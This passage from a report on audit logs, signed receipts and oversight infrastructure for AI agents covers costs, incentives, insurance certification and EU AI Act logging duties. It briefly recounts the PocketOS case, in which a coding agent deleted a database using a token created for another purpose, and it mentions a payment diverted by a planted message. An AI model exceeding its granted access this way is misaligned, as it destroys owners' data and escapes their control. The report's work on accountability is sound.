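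An auditor who has seen the full text can help other readers judge a redaction. OpenAI limited Wijk and colleagues to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than a hundred. The published report opens with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can't verify this statement, but it comes from people who saw the full text.

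Another option is to encrypt the content so that only the owner can read it, as Sello does with receipts. An outside company can then store the log without reading Maria's mail. But an auditor then needs her cooperation, which she may refuse if the record would count against her. An employer could instead split the key between the company and a staff representative, so that neither could open an employee's log alone. This would protect the employee from casual surveillance but slow an urgent investigation.

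Deletion conflicts more directly with a log that is never supposed to change. European data protection law sometimes gives people the right to have data about them erased. In Zhang's formal definition, each log entry contains the content and its hash, and the entry's own hash covers both. If Maria deleted the content, nobody could recompute the entry's hash from what remained, and an auditor might be unable to tell a lawful erasure from tampering.

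The keeper can avoid this by encrypting the content of each task with a separate key and building the Merkle tree from the encrypted data. To erase a task, the keeper destroys its key. The encrypted data stay in place, so all the hashes and proofs still work, but nobody can read the content. Backups and copies held by others also become unreadable, unless they have the key. An auditor's notes and copies that somebody has already decrypted stay readable, as do times and tool names if the keeper left them unencrypted. A payment to a clinic may be revealing even without the amount.

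| Method | What the auditor can still check | What the auditor loses |
|---|---|---|
| Salted hash in place of content | That content disclosed later matches the entry | The ability to search for unknown problems |
| Redaction by field | The disclosed fields | Context in the hidden fields |
| Encryption to the owner | Everything, if the owner cooperates | Access when the owner refuses or loses the key |
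| Destroying the key | That an entry existed and has not changed | The content, permanently |

Destroying a key can also destroy evidence. An operator could erase the invoice task's records the day after the theft and say this was to protect Maria's privacy. The log should record who destroyed each key, when and why, and the system should require a second person's consent to destroy one while a dispute is open. Different entries can have different lifetimes, subject to any legal retention period. Maria might keep the key to a payment until she and the bank can no longer dispute it, and destroy the keys to routine mail searches after a week. If the thief's message turned up in one of those searches, she would have to notice the missing money within that week to prove where the account number came from.

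## Who would run this infrastructure and who would pay

Maria's log is useful in a dispute only if somebody does six jobs: writing policies that limit the agent, enforcing them, issuing receipts, keeping the log, witnessing it by storing its root elsewhere, and auditing it. On a home laptop, either the owner does most of this work or it doesn't get done.

### Candidates for each job

| Candidate | What it can see | What it gains | Where its interests conflict |
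|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts, tool calls and whatever runs on its servers | Customers' trust | The log may show that its model caused a loss |
| Operating-system maker | Files, programs and connections on the device | A safer product | It may sell an agent of its own |
| Employer's security supplier | Tool calls and traffic that pass through its product | Subscription fees | The employer pays, so employees' privacy counts for less |
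| Service called | The requests it receives and its responses | Evidence that it followed instructions | A receipt may document its own mistake |
| Insurer | What its customers disclose, and their claims | More accurate prices and fewer losses | A gap in the log may be a reason to refuse a claim |
| Non-profit | Usually only hashes | Progress on its mission | The companies it watches may be its donors |
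| State | Whatever the law lets it demand | Better enforcement | It may want the logs for surveillance |
| Owner, on their own hardware | Everything the device records | Control and privacy | The owner can edit the log before a dispute |

Whoever writes a good policy must know what the owner wants and what each tool can do. A household will rarely write more than a spending limit, but a company can write a policy once and use it for many runs. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, proposes one template for each kind of task, such as a nightly reconciliation of accounts. The number of policies then depends on how many different tasks there are, not on how often each one runs.

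Silverlock's design also compares the templates with the activity log. It suggests removing a permission that many successful runs never used, or adding one whose absence keeps causing failures. A person has to approve each change, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine, and an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency. The approver is also biased toward granting too much, because that avoids support tickets.

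Enforcement has to happen at a point the agent's actions pass through. The model developer often controls the harness, the operating-system maker controls the sandbox, and a security supplier may control the network boundary. Silverlock recommends checks in both the harness and the network, built so that a bug in one does not disable the other. Cloudflare sells network services, so it has a commercial reason to favour network checks, but the technical case for a second boundary is sound.

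The service that the agent calls is the best issuer of receipts because it does not depend on the operator. Almost anyone can keep a log, including the owner, but someone other than the log's keeper must witness it. An auditor needs the most information and should not judge its own model or its own checks. The same company can reasonably write and enforce policies.

For the plumber's invoice, Maria could set the 200-euro limit, and the harness and the bank could both enforce it. The bank would issue the receipt, the laptop would keep the log, and a non-profit could store the log's root. Maria would need an auditor only if she disputed the payment.

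### What it would cost

Figuera's measurements of Sello, in which services sign receipts for the calls they receive, allow a rough estimate. For an agent that takes 1,000 recorded actions a day:

storage = 1,000 × 467 bytes × 365 ≈ 170 MB a year

creating receipts = 1,000 × 0.454 ms ≈ 0.45 seconds of computing a day

checking receipts = 1,000 × 0.281 ms ≈ 0.28 seconds of computing a day

Large cloud providers have charged roughly two cents per gigabyte per month, so storing 170 MB for a year costs about four cents. Losing one dispute over 180 euros would cost the bank more than decades of such storage.

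The load is more noticeable for large services and public logs. A service that handles 1,000 calls a second would use nearly half a processor core to create receipts. A log for a million agents like this one would receive about 11,600 receipts a second and grow by 170 terabytes a year.

Secure hardware and auditing cost much more than receipts. The enclave server that Jin and colleagues rented would cost almost $1,700 a year if it ran continuously. Wijk and colleagues' study of OpenAI's agents cost about $300 in API credits per transcript. Reading one day's receipts from the agent above would take a person almost 17 hours at one minute each.

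The cost of integration is harder to estimate. To issue receipts, a bank would have to accept a new kind of token, protect a signing key, replace that key if somebody stole it, and get its public key into a registry. Sello's current registry is a signed file that Figuera calls a stopgap, so an early adopter would probably have to redo some of this work.

According to Help Net Security, a developer can add *halo-record*, the open-source package that chains an agent's records, with one line of Python. The operator can install it without anyone else's cooperation, so it is much easier to adopt than signed receipts, which Maria can get only if the bank takes part.

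### Why services may issue too few receipts

Cheap receipts may still be rare. The argument for expecting this has three premises:

1. The benefit of a receipt is spread over many people.
2. The cost falls on whoever issues it.
3. Somebody may use the receipt as evidence against its issuer.

Issuers will therefore produce fewer receipts than would be worthwhile for everybody together. To state this more exactly, let b be a bank's own yearly benefit from issuing receipts, B the benefit to everyone including the bank, c the cost of issuing them, and ℓ the extra compensation the bank expects to pay because of them. The bank will issue receipts only if

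b > c + ℓ,

but they are worth having if

B > c.

The second condition leaves out compensation because it only transfers money from the bank to its customers. Suppose that the receipts cost 10,000 euros a year and are worth 15,000 to the bank and 60,000 to everyone combined. The bank would issue them if it expected no extra claims. If it expected to pay another 20,000 in compensation, it would not issue them even if they cost nothing to produce, because the compensation would exceed the 15,000 it gained.

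Only some of the benefit of receipts is widely spread. Maria gets most of the benefit of a receipt for her own payment, and the bank could charge her for it, but she would have to pay before she knew she needed it. Other people also gain if receipts deter thieves or reveal which agents make mistakes. Receipts are more useful when many services issue them, so the earliest adopters get the least in return.

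The issuer pays, but for a bank that already logs every transaction, the cost is mostly one-time integration work. It would be a heavier burden for a small service with no security staff.

Liability is the most serious of the three, although a receipt can either help or hurt the service that issues it. If the bank has Maria's signed grant and an order signed by her agent, a receipt helps the bank show that it followed instructions. In the PocketOS case, a receipt from the cloud provider Railway would have documented that Railway let a token created for managing web domains delete a storage volume. Services with careless checks therefore have the least reason to issue receipts, even though customers need receipts from them most.

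Competition could narrow this gap if buyers began to see a lack of receipts as a warning. Figuera hopes services with receipts could charge more, but expects this to happen slowly because customers first have to understand what a receipt is worth.

### Buyers who ask for evidence

Companies that buy agent software can already ask vendors for verifiable logs. Brian Kuan, who wrote *halo-record*, told Help Net Security that vendors adopt it voluntarily "because it closes deals". When a customer's security team asks what an agent did with its data, the vendor can offer a certificate designed for conventional software, pay for an expensive new kind of audit, or hand over its own logs. With a chained log, the customer can at least run a check without the vendor's permission. The vendor bears the cost but also wins the contract, which raises b in the first condition above.

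This has mostly not happened yet. Kuan says the package's users are mainly engineers and security researchers trying it out. A household like Maria's does not conduct security reviews, so it gets this protection only if it uses the same products as companies that do.

Kuan gives the software away and plans to earn money from a hosted witness service. Anyone can copy the record format, and Kuan welcomes this, since a competitor's version would still need someone other than the vendor to verify it.

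If vendors pay for the witness, its income will depend on the companies whose logs it checks. Financial auditors have the same problem, but a witness has less room for favouritism because it stores only two numbers, a count and a hash, and doesn't judge the vendor's conduct. It could still replace an old number or fail to disclose that a vendor had stopped reporting. Customers could guard against this by requiring a second witness or keeping their own copies of the numbers.

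### Insurance and the AIUC-1 standard

An insurer that pays for agents' mistakes needs to know how often they happen, and it can make good records a condition of coverage. Fortune (2025) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) had raised $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for agents. Its investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic.

The company's standard, AIUC-1, is voluntary. Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) describes it as a combination of technical tests and accredited audits that companies can pair with insurance. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, got insurance after its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. In August 2026, Cursor, the coding agent that had deleted PocketOS's database in April, added AIUC-1 to its published list of certificates, according to ConductAtlas' *Cursor Security Practices*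 (2026).

An AIUC-1 certificate guarantees less about an agent's logs than a customer might assume. Kuan says that AIUC-1 now requires tamper-evident logging, but in an April 2026 copy of the relevant control, myctrl.tools' *Log model activity*, only logging itself is mandatory and tamper evidence is supplemental. Unless AIUC has tightened the control since then, a certified company may keep a log that it can edit. The typical evidence for the basic requirement is a screenshot of the logging code or its settings, which can show that somebody turned logging on but not that every action was logged.

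The tests provide evidence of how an agent behaves under attack, which an insurer needs to set a price, but they cannot show what the agent did for a particular customer on a given day.

How strict the certification will be depends on who loses money when a certified agent causes damage. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, says in FinTech Global's *ElevenLabs unveils first AI insurance for voice agents* that leading insurers offer cover to companies that earn the certificate. Those insurers have good reason to want demanding tests because they would pay for covered losses. A company that earns fees from certificates has some reason to make them easier to get, unless it also bears part of the losses.

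Insurance can also discourage honest logging, because a company may prefer to record less if a log might show that it broke the terms of its cover. The insurer could respond by refusing any claim without a complete log, but then an honest customer could go unpaid because a crash destroyed a few entries. A fairer rule might require the insurer to pay in full if an outside witness had received regular reports up to the crash.

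### Payment only with a receipt

Figuera also suggests linking receipts to payment. New payment systems for agents, such as those from Stripe and Skyfire, could withhold payment from services that do not issue receipts. This would probably work faster than a trust premium, because merchants want to be paid. Google's payment protocol already has merchants and payment companies return signed receipts, which shows that they will accept receipts when these are part of getting paid.

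A payment company that imposed the rule alone might lose merchants to a competitor, so Figuera treats this as a problem of market design more than of cryptography. The rule would also cover only purchases. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database wasn't buying anything, and many of the most damaging things an agent can do, such as sending a secret to a stranger, involve no payment.

### The precedent of Certificate Transparency

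Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs for website certificates, overcame a similar problem. Companies that issue certificates had little reason to publish evidence of their own mistakes. Google's Chrome began requiring logged certificates for one class of websites in 2015 and extended the rule to almost all new public certificates in 2018. Apple introduced a similar requirement the same year. Issuers complied because a certificate that causes a browser warning is nearly useless to a website.

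A small number of organisations run the logs. They have included Google, Cloudflare, commercial certificate issuers and Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer that relies on sponsors and donations. They generally accept certificates for free because they have other reasons to keep the system working. Google wants its browser's users to be safe, and issuers need working logs to sell certificates. A few large organisations gained enough from the system to pay for it themselves, so not every beneficiary had to contribute.

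Agents have no gatekeeper as powerful as the browser. A browser checks a certificate before the website can use it, but a bank transfer goes through whether or not anybody issues a receipt. The closest equivalent is the harness, which could refuse to call services that don't promise receipts, though today that would leave it almost no services to call. Its maker could start with one class of action, such as payments above a set amount, much as Chrome started with one class of certificate. But receipts can also expose the harness's mistakes, so its maker has less to gain than a browser maker did.

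Websites could also create pressure to adopt agent IDs. Chan expects many websites to want them and suggests that they could use anti-bot software to block any agent without a valid ID, but calls enforcement an open question. Even if enforcement worked, the website could trace the agent, but the owner would still have no receipt from the website.

The logs would also be less useful to the public than certificate logs, because only Maria can read her encrypted receipts. A company would be paying to store data that neither it nor outside researchers could learn much from.

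Agents would also generate far more log entries than websites do. A website needs a new certificate every few months, while one agent with 1,000 recorded actions a day would add 365,000 entries a year. Certificate logs keep out junk by accepting only certificates from recognised issuers. A public log of receipts would need a similar list of recognised services, or a fee, to stop people from filling it with meaningless data.

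These differences make a universal log of agents' actions unlikely to develop the way certificate logs did. A payments-only log is more plausible because relatively few companies process payments, and they can refuse a transaction.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

A legal duty to keep logs would apply even where no one had a commercial interest in keeping them. The EU's AI Act requires logs only for high-risk systems. These are AI systems that are certain regulated products or safety components of them, and systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification.

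The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, including the start and end of each use and the people who verified the results.

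Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, to keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months, according to the text reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Each duty covers only logs under that party's control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, may change the period. Deployers must also monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk of the kind the Act defines.

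None of these articles mentions tamper evidence, receipts or outside witnesses. Stone adds that Article 19 specifies no format. A provider could probably satisfy all of the Act's logging rules with a text file that its own staff can edit.

The duties also do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for regulated products, but the European Union amended the Act in July 2026. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Systems already on the market by then will generally be covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design does not change.

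### Why most personal agents probably fall outside it

Paying a plumber is not among the uses in Annex III. Maria is not a deployer, because the Act's definition, published by the European Commission, excludes personal, non-professional use. The amended law, marked up in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), separately exempts people in her position from deployers' obligations. It also exempts free and open-source systems, unless they are high-risk or fall under the rules on prohibited practices or transparency.

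Maria's exemption does not extend to the company that makes her agent. But even if her agent did count as high-risk, the company would have to keep only the logs it controls. If the only log were on her laptop, no one would have to keep it, because the company would not control it and Maria is exempt.

General-purpose agents are the main uncertainty. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for a broad range of purposes and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising encouraged them. An assistant that its maker promotes for any office task, including sorting job applications, might therefore count as high-risk. The Commission issued the draft for consultation in May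 2026. Such guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The July amendment strengthens the state's role as an auditor. With some exceptions, it gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority over systems whose model and surrounding software come from the same provider. This would include Claude Code but usually not an independent harness that runs another company's model. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to retain data and appoint independent auditors. If it finds that a company has broken the rules, it can recover all its supervision costs in the case from that company. The company would then pay for the audit without being able to choose or dismiss the auditor, unlike a vendor that hires its own witness.

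Figuera proposes a way to give regulators direct access to receipts. A service could encrypt each receipt so that either the owner or a regulator could read it. The regulator could then investigate without the owner's cooperation. This may be reasonable for a high-risk system at a company. For household agents, it would let a state agency read a large part of people's private business and would make the agency's key a target for theft.

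### Who should own the record

Zhang presents PunkGo, the logging system for personal computers, as a way for individuals to comply with the AI Act's logging rules themselves. Private owners probably don't have to comply, so this is a weak reason to use it. Zhang argues more persuasively that people can own their data and still be unable to prove what an agent did with it. The "right to history" would extend ownership to the record of the agent's actions, without requiring owners to control every decision their agents make.

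Owner-held records also have practical advantages. If the agent's developer has the only copy of the log, Maria must ask a possible opponent in a dispute for the evidence she needs. She may also lose her history if she switches to another developer's agent, which gives the first developer a way to keep her as a customer.

The case is even stronger when a few companies hold the logs of millions of people. They could learn what those people buy, whom they write to and how their employers operate. One break-in or court order could expose all of it. The companies could also use the logs to train models or sell products, and they would control much of the evidence about their own models' failures.

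Defenders of central storage can reply that households are bad at keeping records. Laptops break, and an owner who loses the private key under Sello can never read the earlier receipts. A company that holds many customers' logs can also detect patterns that no single owner can. If the same new account number appeared in invoices to 500 customers, the company could warn the 501st. A bank also has little reason to trust a log that only Maria has held.

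These are good reasons to involve a company, but not to let it read everything. It could store an encrypted backup while Maria and someone she trusts each keep part of a recovery key. Agents could report suspicious account numbers without sending the rest of the log, and banks already see payments from many customers to the same account. An outside witness would make it harder for Maria to rewrite entries without the bank finding out.

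Even with encryption, anyone can see on a public Sello log which service signed a receipt and which receipts belong to the same token. An observer might learn that one agent contacts a clinic twice a week, but not whose agent it is. Using a new token for each task would make such patterns harder to find, but observers could still identify the clinic.

Few owners will set up encrypted backups, recovery keys and witnesses themselves. Operating-system makers are well placed to provide them by default because they already back up people's devices. But Apple, Google and Microsoft also sell AI assistants, so someone else would have to act as the witness.
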